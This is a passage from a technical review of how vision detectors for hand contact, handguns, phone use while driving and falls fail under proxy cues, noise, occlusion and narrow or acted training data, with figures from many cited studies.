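The choice of clips is a more serious limitation. Both studies used the same 4,021 clips, and the annotators kept only clear, intentional touches. Every test clip contains at least one touch, and the average is about one per 125 frames. The clips therefore leave out long periods in which hands move without starting to touch anything, which is when a proxy cue causes the most errors. Nguyen and colleagues also treated repeated tapping on one object as a single period of contact, so their scores are weak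 evidence of how well a detector finds separate taps on a phone.

### Using hands to filter guns and phones

Hands can help a detector filter out false detections of handheld objects. A held gun is next to a wrist, so the detector can discard gun-like shapes on walls or in the background.

*SHOP* (Ganguly, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) uses a filter of this kind for small objects in general. The filter estimates how many pixels make up a centimetre, usually from the width of the person's head, and draws a box extending 18 cm in each direction from the wrist. To pass, a detection must overlap one of these boxes by a set amount and not be too large. In most of the better configurations, high-confidence detections skipped the filter.

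On photographs of everyday handheld objects, the filter removed 64% to 70% of the false alarms, but also 13% to 33% of the correct detections. It lowered average precision in every configuration. For the largest of the three detectors tested, average precision fell from 47.9 to between 43.7 and 45.6 when high-confidence detections skipped the filter, and to between 35.7 and 39.3 when every detection went through it. The share of false alarms removed also overstates the filter's practical benefit, because the tests kept detections with confidence scores as low as 0.001, which most users would already have discarded with an ordinary threshold.

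A wrist filter cannot remove a false alarm on an object that a person is holding. A held gun is almost always near a wrist, but so is a held phone, and people hold phones far more often. The remaining false alarms are therefore concentrated on held objects, which are the most likely to cause trouble. Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025), in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, show an early version of their detector reporting both a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer as guns. Their final collection of 9,500 images lists only 50 as benign, so a detector has few examples from which to learn the difference.

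Body pose adds a second cue. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, compared two networks that examine the area around each hand. One sees only the hand and whatever is in it, while the other also receives a stick figure of the person's body. They tested both on 300 images from a YouTube collection that had also supplied training images, and on 300 surveillance-style images from a collection that was new to the networks. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

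| Test images | Information used | Guns found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Hand only | 219 of 297 | 6 |
| YouTube | Hand and pose | 249 of 297 | 22 |
| New collection | Hand only | 61 of 300 | 2 |
| New collection | Hand and pose | 101 of 300 | 11 |

Pose helped find more guns in both sets, and it also raised more false alarms. Both effects have the same explanation. In one image, a hand almost completely hides the gun, and the network with pose information finds it because the person is clearly in a shooting stance. In another, the combination of a stance and some other object in the hand produces a false alarm that the hand-only network avoids. The training images came from shooting practice, a video game and films of a man in shooting poses, so a shooting stance nearly always came with a gun. Outside such images, someone aiming a phone to take a photograph may stand in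 much the same way. (Reports of a gun alert in Baltimore County also attributed it to a hand position.)

Pose information can sometimes also remove a false alarm. In one example from Maligireddy and colleagues, their detector reports a student's book as a gun without pose information but not with it. Whether pose helps overall depends on how often people in the footage adopt a shooting stance without a gun, which neither study measured.

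Police cameras that detect drivers using phones look for a similar combination of hand and object. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the MONOcam system finds a car's windscreen and searches the driver's side for hands, devices and phone holders. If it finds a device in a hand and not in a holder, it saves a photograph for an employee to review. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* describes a driver who was fined after scratching his head. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) describes another who was holding an ice pack to her face after having a tooth removed. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. If an employee approved the photographs, as the procedure requires, then a raised hand can also mislead a person looking at a still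 image.

### Do trained detectors work in new scenes?

These failures may be due to crude filters and small training sets, and a large enough network may learn to detect the event itself. Results from the touch detectors partly support this, but several of the studies did not test whether the scores hold up on footage recorded elsewhere.

In *Improving and Evaluating Hand-Object Interaction Detection*, Darkhalil, Damen and Fouhey (2026) present HOI-DETR, a network that finds hands in single images, along with any objects the hands are touching. For instance, it should ignore a pan on the stove but report the same pan once someone takes hold of it. They trained the network on Hands23, a collection of over 200,000 images, and then tested it on other collections without retraining.

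| Study | Target | Average precision, familiar collection | Average precision, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkhalil and colleagues | Hands | 93.1 | 74.0 to 98.5 |
| Darkhalil and colleagues | Touched objects | 86.5 | 76.6, 72.6 and 55.8 |
| Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues | Guns, using hand and pose | 83.9 | 34.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Touches, within two frames | 71.4 | None reported |

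The score of 55.8 came from a collection of first-person videos of biology experiments, the only new collection in which Darkhalil and colleagues could score both hands and touched objects. The score for hands was 86.6, only 6.5 points lower than on Hands23, but the score for touched objects was 30.7 points lower. An older detector trained on Hands23 showed the same pattern, with drops of 10.8 points for hands and 33.4 for touched objects. Both networks could still find hands in an unfamiliar place but were much less reliable at identifying what the hands were touching. Some of the loss may be unrelated to contact, because transparent laboratory equipment is hard to outline whether or not anyone is holding it.

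The score of 72.6 comes from short kitchen sequences centred on the moment when someone picks up an object or puts it down. Darkhalil and colleagues chose these moments because a detector is more likely to report contact wrongly when a hand is about to touch an object than when it is far from any object. They also replaced the part of the network that links each hand to its object with a rule that picks the nearest object. On Hands23, the F1 score for these links fell from 95.6% to 86.1%. Nearness is probably an even weaker cue than the scores reflect, because the rule only had to choose among objects that the network had already identified as touched.

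The gun detector's performance dropped far more than the living-room recogniser's, and it failed in the opposite way. Its recall fell from 84% to 34% on the new collection, while its precision hardly changed, from 92% to 90%. That precision is not good evidence that the detector would raise few false alarms in a station or a school, because the new images all showed people holding handguns. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues name phones, keys and wallets as a likely source of false alarms that they had yet to address.

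## Noise, background motion and hidden objects

A detector that has learned the right cue can still fail if the picture is poor. Sensor noise and irrelevant movement create candidate events when nothing has happened. Occlusion hides the evidence that would confirm a real event or rule out a false one. In the storeroom, a flickering lamp might set off false alarms all night, while someone with their back to the camera could lift a parcel undetected. If only the person's elbow is visible, the detector has a much weaker cue than the parcel would provide.

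### One noisy pixel

Frame differencing, the frame-by-frame subtraction that Rashidi's motion detector performs with a threshold of 30 brightness levels, shows how noise turns into candidates.

Suppose a pixel shows a blank wall with a true brightness of 120. Noise shifts each reading by a random amount that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s. If one frame reads 104 and the next reads 137, the difference is 33, so the pixel counts as moving. When the noise in the two frames is independent, the variances add, so the difference has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of s√2, or about 1.41s.

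| Noise in each frame (s) | Noise in the difference | Still pixels that cross the threshold | Number in a 1280 × 720 frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.0022% | 20 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 3.4% | 31,000 |

Doubling the noise multiplies the number of false candidates by about 1,500, because the threshold goes from 4.2 standard deviations away from zero to 2.1, and the tails of a Gaussian shrink very quickly over that range.

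Raising the threshold to 60 would bring the number back down to 20, but the detector would miss more real movement. If a finger is 50 levels brighter than the background and s is 10, a pixel that the finger moves onto crosses a threshold of 30 about 92% of the time, but a threshold of 60 only 24% of the time.

A better remedy is to ignore isolated pixels. If the program keeps only solid 3 × 3 blocks of moving pixels, the 31,000 scattered ones will almost never form a block. Even at s = 20, noise would produce only about 13 blocks per frame. However, this calculation assumes that noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, which is often untrue of compressed video.

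### Compression, light and reflections

JPEG and most video formats compress the picture in small blocks, so one error can change a whole block. A frame-differencing program may then detect that block as a small moving object.

Trained detectors may cope better with compression than with noise. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for detectors that work on infrared images, scores ranged from 44 to 63 under JPEG compression and from 15 to 23 under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. The comparison depends on how severe the researchers made each corruption, so it doesn't show that compression is harmless.

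A change in lighting, such as a lamp being switched on, can push most of a frame over the detector's threshold at once, and the camera's automatic exposure may then change the brightness again. Reflections move with the real object, so someone walking past a glass door may produce two moving patches, one of them in the wrong place.

Lighting also changes the colours that a skin filter depends on. To handle this, Betancourt, Marcenaro and colleagues (2016), in *Left/Right Hand Segmentation in Egocentric Videos*, trained a separate colour model on each labelled frame in a set. For a new frame, their program combined the models from the labelled frames with the most similar colours. It then discarded small patches, and patches far from the edges where the camera wearer's arms enter the picture, to remove some of the skin-coloured background. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable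 and Robust Hand Detection via Pixel-wise Prediction*, describe manually designed colour and shape features in general as not robust to changes in lighting and background.

### Screens, pets and patterned curtains

Background motion is harder to filter out than noise because it forms solid patches that last for many frames. *EventHOI* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often background motion caused errors in a pair of smart glasses.

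The glasses are meant to record people handling objects. To save power, the colour camera stays off until a low-power sensor detects movement that looks like hands at work. This sensor is an event camera, which reports only the pixels whose brightness changes.

The wearer's movement changes nearly every pixel, so the system stops recording when a motion sensor detects walking. It also uses a gyroscope to subtract the effect of head turns, then discards moving patches that cover less than 5% of the picture. If anything remains, the colour camera starts recording. In a test on an existing collection of first-person video, the camera took about one frame every two seconds with the correction for head and body movement, compared with almost one per second, the maximum, without it.

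Ten people then wore the glasses for a total of 20 hours in homes, offices and an open workspace. The researchers assigned each person a type of activity, such as cooking or leisure, and asked them to behave naturally. Several kinds of background made the glasses record when they should not have:

| Cause | Extra windows captured |
|---|---|
| Television pictures | 3.8% |
| Repetitive textures, such as blinds, tiles and keyboards | 1.7% |
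| Phone screens | 1.2% |
| Bystanders and pets | 0.3% |

The textures could produce apparent motion even when they were still. The system estimates motion by finding where each small patch of one frame has gone in the next, but many patches of a tiled wall look the same, so it can match the wrong ones. Wrong matches produce apparent movement in opposite directions, which the correction for head turns cannot remove.

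Zhang and colleagues do not say whether these percentages are shares of all windows or only of captured ones. If they are shares of all the five-second windows in 20 hours, television caused about 550 unnecessary recordings, or 27 an hour. The rate while a television was on must have been higher, since the average includes time when none was in view.

The errors hardly matter for these glasses, because screens, bystanders and pets together added about 20 milliwatts to the power consumption. But a fall alarm would be useless if the television made it call a nurse 27 times an hour.

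A stricter filter would have removed more of these errors, but also real events. When Zhang and colleagues raised the minimum patch size above 5%, the activity log became much less accurate because the filter began to discard real hand movements. Some activities, such as holding a remote control, involve almost no motion, so the glasses take a frame every ten seconds even when nothing seems to be moving.

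### Corruption tests on trained detectors

Researchers often test trained detectors by adding artificial noise, blur or weather to the test images. The labels remain valid, so researchers can compare a detector's scores on the same images with and without these effects.

*OD-VIRAT* (2025) did this with surveillance footage, using Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and rubber-like warping, each at five strengths. The scores below are mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object types and several overlap requirements. The second column is the average over all kinds and strengths of damage.

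| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR (ResNet50, two-stage) | 75.0 | 49.0 | 35% |
| RetinaNet (ResNet50) | 70.2 | 44.5 | 37% |
| RTMDet Large | 59.2 | 47.0 | 21% |
| YOLOX Large | 52.9 | 41.1 | 22% |

RetinaNet scored 11 points higher than RTMDet on clean images but 2.5 points lower on corrupted ones, so choosing between them on clean scores alone could mean picking the worse detector for a bad camera.

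How much a detector's performance drops depends partly on the kind of image corruption used to test it. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three versions of YOLO and another detector, RT-DETR, on a standard collection of photographs. All four got steadily worse as the corruption increased, but corruptions designed to disrupt detectors generally caused larger drops in performance than those designed to imitate plausible losses of picture quality.

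In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) based their image corruptions on the physics of smoke, dust, rain and darkness. They tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone images, using two collections, one of which shows actors pretending to be lost or injured. They set each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, because a rescue team could not retune it during a search.

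On the collection with actors, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11%. When the simulated light fell to about a twenty-second of its original level, which the researchers describe as dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both collections. Average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, also collapsed, so the frozen threshold did not cause the failure. In 300 real drone images taken at night, 2 of the 759 people were found.

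Simple measures of picture quality did not predict these losses well. At the highest strength, simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast to almost the same level, but one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

Noise had the opposite effect on Rashidi's system, lowering its precision but leaving its recall at 75%. Frame differencing treats any large change as a candidate, so noise produces more candidates. A trained network relies on patterns that darkness and noise can erase. The resulting misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because a frame with no detections looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector missed someone.

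### What a hand hides

Occlusion can cause misses even in a bright, clean picture. When the camera is worn on the head, the back of the hand often faces the lens and hides the fingertips and whatever they are touching. A closed hand can completely hide a small object such as a screw.

A detector that examines one frame at a time can hardly tell a hand hiding a screw from an empty hand. Chakraborty and Hebert (2021), in *Learning to Track Object Position through Occlusion*, tried to solve this by giving a detector a memory of earlier frames. They tested it on furniture-assembly videos from the internet, in which hands and tools often covered the screws, nuts and bolts. When a part was out of sight, they labelled their best guess of its position.

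The single-frame detector had a mean average precision of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best version with memory scored 0.26. Both scores are low, and they combine hidden and visible parts, so they also reflect how hard it is to find small objects. With memory, stored information that did not move with the object left a trail that caused false alarms. The detector also learned which things usually covered objects, and it failed when something unfamiliar did.

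Hands can also hide each other. When two hands touch, a colour filter marks them as one large patch, which a later step may treat as a single hand. Betancourt and colleagues split such patches using the outlines of the two hands in the previous frame, which works only if the hands started apart.

When part of a hand is hidden, the output of a landmark model can be more misleading than a missed detection. *Hand Visibility Detector* (Hara, Hatano and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models output a position for every joint without indicating which joints are in view. The model infers the position of a hidden fingertip from the rest of the hand, so the hand may look plausible even though the camera did not record what that finger did.

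Hara and colleagues added a small network that estimates the probability that each joint is visible. On 5,374 varied images from the web and first-person video, the network had an F1 score of 89.6%. They then used the probabilities to combine views from several cameras, giving less weight to joints that were probably hidden. This reduced the average position error by up to 10.1%, with the largest reduction on a dataset with few views and heavy occlusion. Images therefore contain information about which joint positions are guesses, though most models don't output it.

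Ordinary rooms seem to be difficult for hand models in general. *Hoi!* (2025) reports that one model placed 70% of hand joints close enough to their reference positions overall, with scores ranging from 54% in a kitchen to 76% in a bedroom. The same model scored between 84% and 89% on three established collections. The researchers attribute the lower scores to fast hands, natural handling of objects and low resolution. Software generated the reference positions, so some of the errors may be in those positions rather than in the model's output.

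### A fall test with partly hidden bodies

Haque, Kosinski and colleagues (2026) tested occlusion more directly in *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection*, using a collection of 30 acted falls and 40 everyday activities. They trained their detectors on clips in which the whole body was mostly visible, and tested them on 18 clips in which it was partly hidden most of the time, by the person's own body or by the edge of the picture. The people who fell in the test clips did not fall in the training clips.

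The researchers compared two ways of turning a video into moving points. OpenPose, a widely used pose estimator, looks for 25 named joints, such as hips and knees. The alternative learns 20 points that need not correspond to particular body parts. In both cases, a second network then uses the points to detect falls.

They also ran the comparison with a random split of the same collection, which gave 14 test clips. The average counts below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report for five training runs.

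| Points used | Test clips | Falls found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named joints | Random split | 5.4 of 6 | 1.8 in 8 clips |
| Named joints | Partly hidden | 4.2 of 9 | 1.4 in 9 clips |
| Learned points | Random split | 5.8 of 6 | 0.4 in 8 clips |
| Learned points | Partly hidden | 8.0 of 9 | 4.0 in 9 clips |

Occlusion reduced recall with named joints from 90% to 47%. Haque and colleagues attribute this to OpenPose having to search for joints that are out of view, which can lead it to report them where they would normally be. The learned points can settle on whatever is still visible, and recall with them fell only from 97% to 89%. But occlusion also caused false alarms with these points in almost half of the everyday clips, compared with almost none on the random split.

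Some of the difference may come from how the researchers processed the points. Both systems fill gaps by drawing a straight line between the last reliable position and the next one. The system with learned points also passes its confidence in each point to the second network, while the system with named joints discards that information. Each system also had its own threshold, chosen on clips with fully visible bodies, and one threshold may have made its system report falls more readily.

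The test is also very small. The learned points had the higher F1 score in all six comparisons, but every comparison used the same 18 clips. In three of them, the researchers replaced half the frames with forecasts to save bandwidth. In the run they report in full, recall then fell to 24% for named joints and 78% for learned points. Results from a second collection somewhat support their explanation. When the system used every frame, named joints did better on people who were well framed, but had little or no advantage on people who were often partly out of view.

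### How artificial damage differs from the real thing

Most corruption tests treat a video's frames as separate images. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises this practice for ignoring the relationship between frames. One such test, *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and imitates video compression by applying JPEG compression to the frames.

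Real cameras often have some noise that stays the same from one frame to the next, and frame differencing subtracts it out. If the noise has standard deviation s in each frame and correlation ρ between successive frames, the standard deviation of the difference is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 10 and ρ = 0.75, this is 7.1, compared with 14.1 for uncorrelated noise, and the number of still pixels over the threshold falls from 31,000 to 20. A test that generated fresh noise for every frame would therefore make this detector look far worse than it would be on such a camera.

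Some newer methods keep the damage consistent over time. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) describes masks for weather, lighting, occlusion and camera motion that carry over from frame to frame.

Scale is another difficulty. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the length of their motion blur in proportion to the picture size, so at full strength it was 100 pixels long in one collection and 16 in the other. Most of the people in both collections were of broadly similar size in pixels, so the blur could smear a person in the first over several times their own width but only slightly blurred one in the second.

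Artificial masks also usually cover parts of the picture at random, while real occlusion is often caused by the event itself. A hand covers a screw because it is picking it up, and someone who falls may end up behind the sofa. A random mask is just as likely to cover an empty patch of floor, so a detector could cope well with random masks and still miss events that hide the people or objects involved.

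It is also unclear how much detectors gain from training on damaged images. *Robust Onion* (2026) notes that researchers often train with artificial noise to improve results on real tasks, such as driving in fog. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on mildly darkened images, which raised recall on the darkest artificial images from zero to between 6% and 19%. But the detectors got worse in some other conditions, and the improvement did not carry over to real night images.

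*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) is more favourable to artificial damage as a test. It examined methods that label every pixel in a driving scene, and found a very strong correlation between their scores on artificially damaged images and their scores in real bad weather and darkness. The two findings are compatible, because the correlation means only that the methods that do best on artificial damage also tend to do best on real damage. All of them could still do much worse in a real storm than in a simulated one, and training on the simulation might not help.

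Training a detector on one kind of damaged footage may also do little to help it handle another kind. Haque and colleagues trained their fall detectors on extra copies of each clip with altered brightness, added blur and noise, and rotation. None of these changes hid part of the body, and the detector with named joints still missed more than half of the falls when the body was partly out of sight.

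## What acted events and narrow datasets leave out

Staged recordings leave out much more than partly hidden bodies. People perform the event on purpose, usually in a few rooms and in front of a few cameras. Because acted events and narrow settings tend to occur together, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a detector's failures on real footage. Falls offer the best evidence, because researchers have compared acted falls with genuine ones and run the same detectors on both.

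### How acted falls differ from genuine ones

UP-Fall, one of the staged collections that Schneider and colleagues used, is fairly typical. According to *Reduction of Vision-Based Models for Fall Detection*, 17 healthy young people performed five kinds of fall and six everyday activities, three times each, in one laboratory room. The lighting was constant and the cameras were fixed. *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that all the datasets with verifiable details came from controlled settings and none included older adults.

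People who fall on purpose also tend to protect themselves. Mastorakis (2018), in *Unrepresentative video data*, reviewed 12 public collections and described actors putting out their arms or turning sideways to spare their knees. The rooms had little furniture, most of it against the walls, so it rarely hid anyone.

Mastorakis also tried to measure this hesitation, using 48 acted collapses from one collection and YouTube videos of young people who had hyperventilated until they fainted. Mastorakis plotted the head's downward speed over time for each fall and compared the curves using the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one curve to the nearest point on the other. The distance from a real faint was 0.53 metres per second for one convincing acted collapse and 2.93 for a hesitant one. Only 7 of the 48 acted collapses resembled the real faints.

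Acted falls may be more careful than a real faint, in which the person cannot break the fall, and smoother than a real stumble, in which the person often can. *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms* argues that volunteers falling onto a cushioned surface do not make the movements people use to soften a real impact. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* describes two comparisons of acted and genuine falls using motion sensors. In one, acted and genuine falls followed a similar overall pattern but differed in timing and in the force of the impact. In the other, genuine backward falls were jerkier than acted ones.

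Acted falls also differ from real ones after the person lands. The performers in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), a test on low-resolution thermal video, got up within seconds, so the model treated several of their falls as deliberate. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) uses "intent-to-fall" for the cues people give when they know they are about to fall. If everyone in the training clips prepares to fall, a detector can learn to detect the preparation instead of the fall.

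### The same network on acted falls and accidents

Collections are hard to compare when each defines a fall differently. Schneider and colleagues therefore relabelled every video with one scheme of 16 activities. The scheme distinguishes a fall (an uncontrolled descent) from lying down on purpose, and "fallen" (on the ground after a fall) from "lying". Medical professionals had told them it was essential to label the fall separately from the time on the ground afterwards, because a long time on the floor is itself dangerous.

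Together, the eight staged collections show 101 people from 29 camera views and last 14 hours, counting each scene once. Schneider and colleagues trained a separate copy of VideoMAE, a video network, on each of seven collections. They left out the eighth because it has only one performer and could not be split by person. They tested each copy on people from its own collection who were not in its training data, and on most of the 818 accident videos.

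| Trained on | Camera views | Recall, own collection → accidents | Specificity, own collection → accidents | F1, own collection → accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 6 | 100% → 56.8% | 100% → 94.8% | 100% → 58.8% |
| CMDFall | 7 | 91.2% → 51.1% | 99.3% → 86.9% | 93.0% → 52.3% |
| GMDCSA24 | 3 | 76.5% → 37.8% | 93.4% → 96.7% | 74.3% → 47.0% |
| EDF | 2 | 100% → 15.6% | 100% → 98.6% | 100% → 24.8% |
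| UP-Fall | 2 | 57.9% → 9.5% | 99.8% → 99.6% | 72.9% → 16.9% |
| OCCU | 2 | 100% → 8.7% | 97.7% → 98.4% | 94.1% → 14.5% |
| CaucaFall | 1 | 100% → 8.0% | 94.7% → 98.9% | 90.0% → 13.8% |

The four models with perfect recall on their own collections were each tested there on only one or two people, so those scores are imprecise. The drops are still far too large to be due to chance.

The number of camera views in each collection fits the models' results much better than the amount of footage does. Recall was between 38% and 57% for the three collections with at least three views, and between 8% and 16% for the other four. The Le2i model found six times as large a share of the accidental falls as the UP-Fall model, although Le2i has only 0.8 hours of footage showing 9 people and UP-Fall has 4.6 hours showing 17. Seven collections are too few to settle whether the number of views explains the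 results, and the collections differ in other ways. In OCCU, for example, many falls end behind a bed.

The CMDFall row isn't quite comparable with the others. If p is the share of test clips that are falls, R is recall and f is 1 minus specificity, then

F1 = 2Rp ÷ (Rp + p + f(1 − p)).

Solving this for p gives about 12% for six of the models but 23% for CMDFall. Schneider and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have cut or sampled the accident videos in two ways. If 23% of the clips were falls and Le2i's recall and specificity stayed the same, its F1 score would be about 65% instead of 58.8%.

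### Too few reports or too many

All seven models missed more falls in the accident videos, but not all of them reported too few falls overall. The UP-Fall model's recall and specificity imply that it reported a fall in about 1.5% of the accident clips, when about 12% contained one.

The CMDFall model wrongly reported falls in 0.7% of the non-fall clips from its own collection and in 13.1% of those from the accident videos, about 19 times as often. It also missed nearly half of the real falls. Just over half of its reports were correct, but the total number of reports hid the errors because the false alarms and missed falls almost cancelled out. The model reported a fall in about 22% of clips, and 23% contained one.

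The two models may have learned different things. A network trained on falls in only one room may recognise few falls elsewhere, while one that has learned a broad cue, such as rapid downward movement, may also mistake jumps and dives for falls. Schneider and colleagues did not test this explanation. Some of the CMDFall model's false positives may also be due to the accident videos, which show sports and other fast activities that are rare in a living room.

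Poor generalisation therefore has no typical symptom. The large number of touch points in Rashidi's study and the UP-Fall model's lack of detections can both come from settings or training that suit only one kind of recording. Missed detections are easier to overlook, but in a home, where falls are much rarer than in these clips, even a modest rise in false positives can make an alarm useless.

### Another laboratory can be as difficult as an accident

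Schneider and colleagues also tested the CMDFall model on other staged collections. Its F1 score was 80.0% on CaucaFall, 79.1% on Le2i and 61.1% on GMDCSA24, but only 21.1% on UP-Fall, 9.5% on EDF and zero on OCCU. It did worse on those last three than on the accident videos, even though healthy volunteers acted the falls in both the training and test clips. A new room, camera position or way of falling was enough to make it fail. At least part of the loss on accident videos therefore probably comes from narrow training data and not from the acting.

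More varied training data should help if so. These are the F1 scores on the accident videos for models with different training material:

| Training videos | Fall | Fallen |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 52.3% | 16.6% |
| All eight staged collections | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic | 64.2% | 42.3% |
| Staged and synthetic | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Staged, synthetic and a tenth of the accident videos | 76.0% | 53.6% |

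Schneider and colleagues attribute the improvement from pooling to variety, because the amount of footage grew only from 49.8 to 61.5 hours when every camera is counted. But the footage doubled from 7 to 14 hours when each scene is counted once. The improvement also depends on using CMDFall for comparison. Le2i's adjusted score of about 65% is higher than the pooled model's 61.2%, so it is unclear whether pooling beats the best single collection.

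The synthetic videos are 12,000 five-second clips from Wan 2.2, a video generator, each with a different person and setting. The people range from toddlers to the elderly, and the falls have 30 causes, such as slipping on ice. The generator tended to show people smiling as they fell, so the researchers specified expressions such as panic in its prompts. Many clips show someone staying on the ground, which the staged collections rarely show.

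The synthetic and accident videos probably helped partly because both include many outdoor scenes, which the staged collections lack. Synthetic training also works better in some places than others. On CMDFall's own indoor test clips, the model trained only on synthetic video had an F1 score of 66.1%, compared with 93.0% for the model trained on CMDFall.

The largest improvement came from adding about 80 genuine accident videos, which raised the F1 score for falls by 10.4 points. Adding 9,600 synthetic clips to the staged ones (the other 2,400 were for validation and testing) had raised it by 4.4. The accident videos came from the same internet collection as the test videos, so the model may have learned their filming style as well as what real falls look like. Learning the filming style would also help in practice if the extra footage came from the home or ward where the detector will run.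 *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) describes collecting such footage by reviewing a detector's alerts and sampling periods without any. The sampling matters because a detector that raises alerts as rarely as the UP-Fall model would give reviewers almost no alerts to review.

These scores all come from clips already cut into separate activities. In another test, a network had to divide whole videos into activities itself, and each segment counted as correct only if it overlapped the true time span by at least half. When trained on staged videos, the network had an F1 score across all activities of 72.7% on staged videos and 20.3% on accidents. Adding synthetic training videos raised the accident score to 28.6%.

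### Multimodal language models find genuine falls easier

A model that wasn't trained on acted falls need not have these problems. Schneider and colleagues had Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two language models that also accept video, assign each clip one of the 16 activities. On the accident videos, the models found 85% and 88% of falls, with specificities of 81% and 79%. Their F1 scores were 67.8% and 68.0%, slightly above the 65.6% for the network trained on staged and synthetic video.

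Acted falls were harder for the models to detect. Qwen3-VL had a recall of 54% on CMDFall and 21% on UP-Fall, while InternVL3.5 had 85% and 77%. Perhaps the models classified the acted falls as deliberate, as the model in the thermal test did. Their training data may also have included more internet videos than laboratory recordings.

Neither model was good at recognising that someone had already fallen. Their F1 scores for this were 29.2% and 31.0%, compared with 42.3% for the network trained on synthetic clips. On UP-Fall, they labelled at least 95% of fallen people as "lying", a label that would normally raise no alarm. A two-second clip of someone motionless on the floor may not show how they got there.

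These models also need tuning. In one comparison, giving Qwen3-VL a longer description of the task raised its recall from 85% to 95% but lowered its specificity from 76% to 56%, so changing the wording works rather like moving a threshold. Schneider and colleagues compared different wordings on the accident videos themselves, so the final scores are probably a little optimistic.

### Handguns in acted and real crimes

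Gun detectors show a larger drop between acted and real footage, but image quality accounts for some of it. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined two collections of acted attacks with frames from 74 surveillance videos of real robberies and shootings. Five detectors trained on the acted images had an average precision between 3.7 and 11.7 on the real ones. The same five designs scored between 43.4 and 57.4 when trained on other frames from the real crimes.

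The real footage had a resolution of 320 × 240, and the average handgun in it was 16 pixels across, compared with 25 and 47 in the acted collections. The detectors' scores for finding people also fell, from between 86.5 and 89.5 on the acted footage to between 16.0 and 64.4 on the real footage. Robbers and actors look much alike, so a drop this large suggests that small, blurry images caused much of the trouble with guns too.

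Adding the acted footage did not help even when real footage was available. Yellapragada and colleagues trained each of five designs first on the acted attacks and then on the real crimes. Compared with starting from a general collection of photographs, this lowered the handgun score for four designs and left the fifth unchanged. These detectors are several years old, and newer ones may do better. Published tests of the more recent detectors that combine guns with body pose do not show whether they do, because the tests still contain few harmless objects.

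### A new city without any actors

One track of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a computer-vision competition, tested the effect of narrow training data that contained no acted events. Teams trained detectors on about 13,000 images of traffic in a US city. The organisers then tested the detectors on hidden images from that city and from a European city that was not in the training data.

Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) gives separate scores for the two cities. Milestone helped organise the track.

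| Mean average precision (0 to 1) | US city | European city | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0.517 | 0.294 | −43% |
| Small objects | 0.094 | 0.042 | −55% |
| Large objects | 0.639 | 0.404 | −37% |

These figures come from a reference evaluation, and the article does not identify the detector. It also gives no score for a detector trained on the European city, so some of the drop could reflect harder images there. (Milestone has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers developers access to varied traffic footage.)

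Competitors could not rely on their scores from the familiar US city to choose the best detector. In *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, Kim (2026) trained a detector further on enlarged images, and its score on held-back images from that city rose from 0.767 to 0.789. But on the hidden images from both cities, it scored 0.347, while the original detector scored 0.365 when given enlarged images without further training. The further-trained detector had a higher confidence threshold, which probably lowered its score somewhat. The server reported only one score for the two cities together, so Kim could not tell in which city the loss occurred.

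The winning team, Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), used more varied material. In *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, they first trained their network to locate any kind of object in images from several public traffic collections. Increasing the number of images from 25,000 to 40,000 improved the results. Their final score of 0.475 was again for both cities together, so some of the improvement may have been in the familiar city.

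### Are accident videos a fair test?

Accident videos from the internet are also unrepresentative. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their videos contain too many spectacular falls, such as those from heights or during sport, and too few of the ordinary stumbles that are most common in elderly care. Frail older people rarely appear in them. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* describes older people's falls as slower and more varied, often happening at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms.

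This selection could make the test either too easy or too hard. A slow fall in a dark bathroom may be much harder to detect than a clearly visible fall off a skateboard. But the camera often moves in accident videos, while a home monitoring camera would be fixed and indoors, as in the staged collections. The UP-Fall model's recall of 9.5% is strong evidence that its training was too narrow, but it doesn't predict how many falls the model would miss in a care home.

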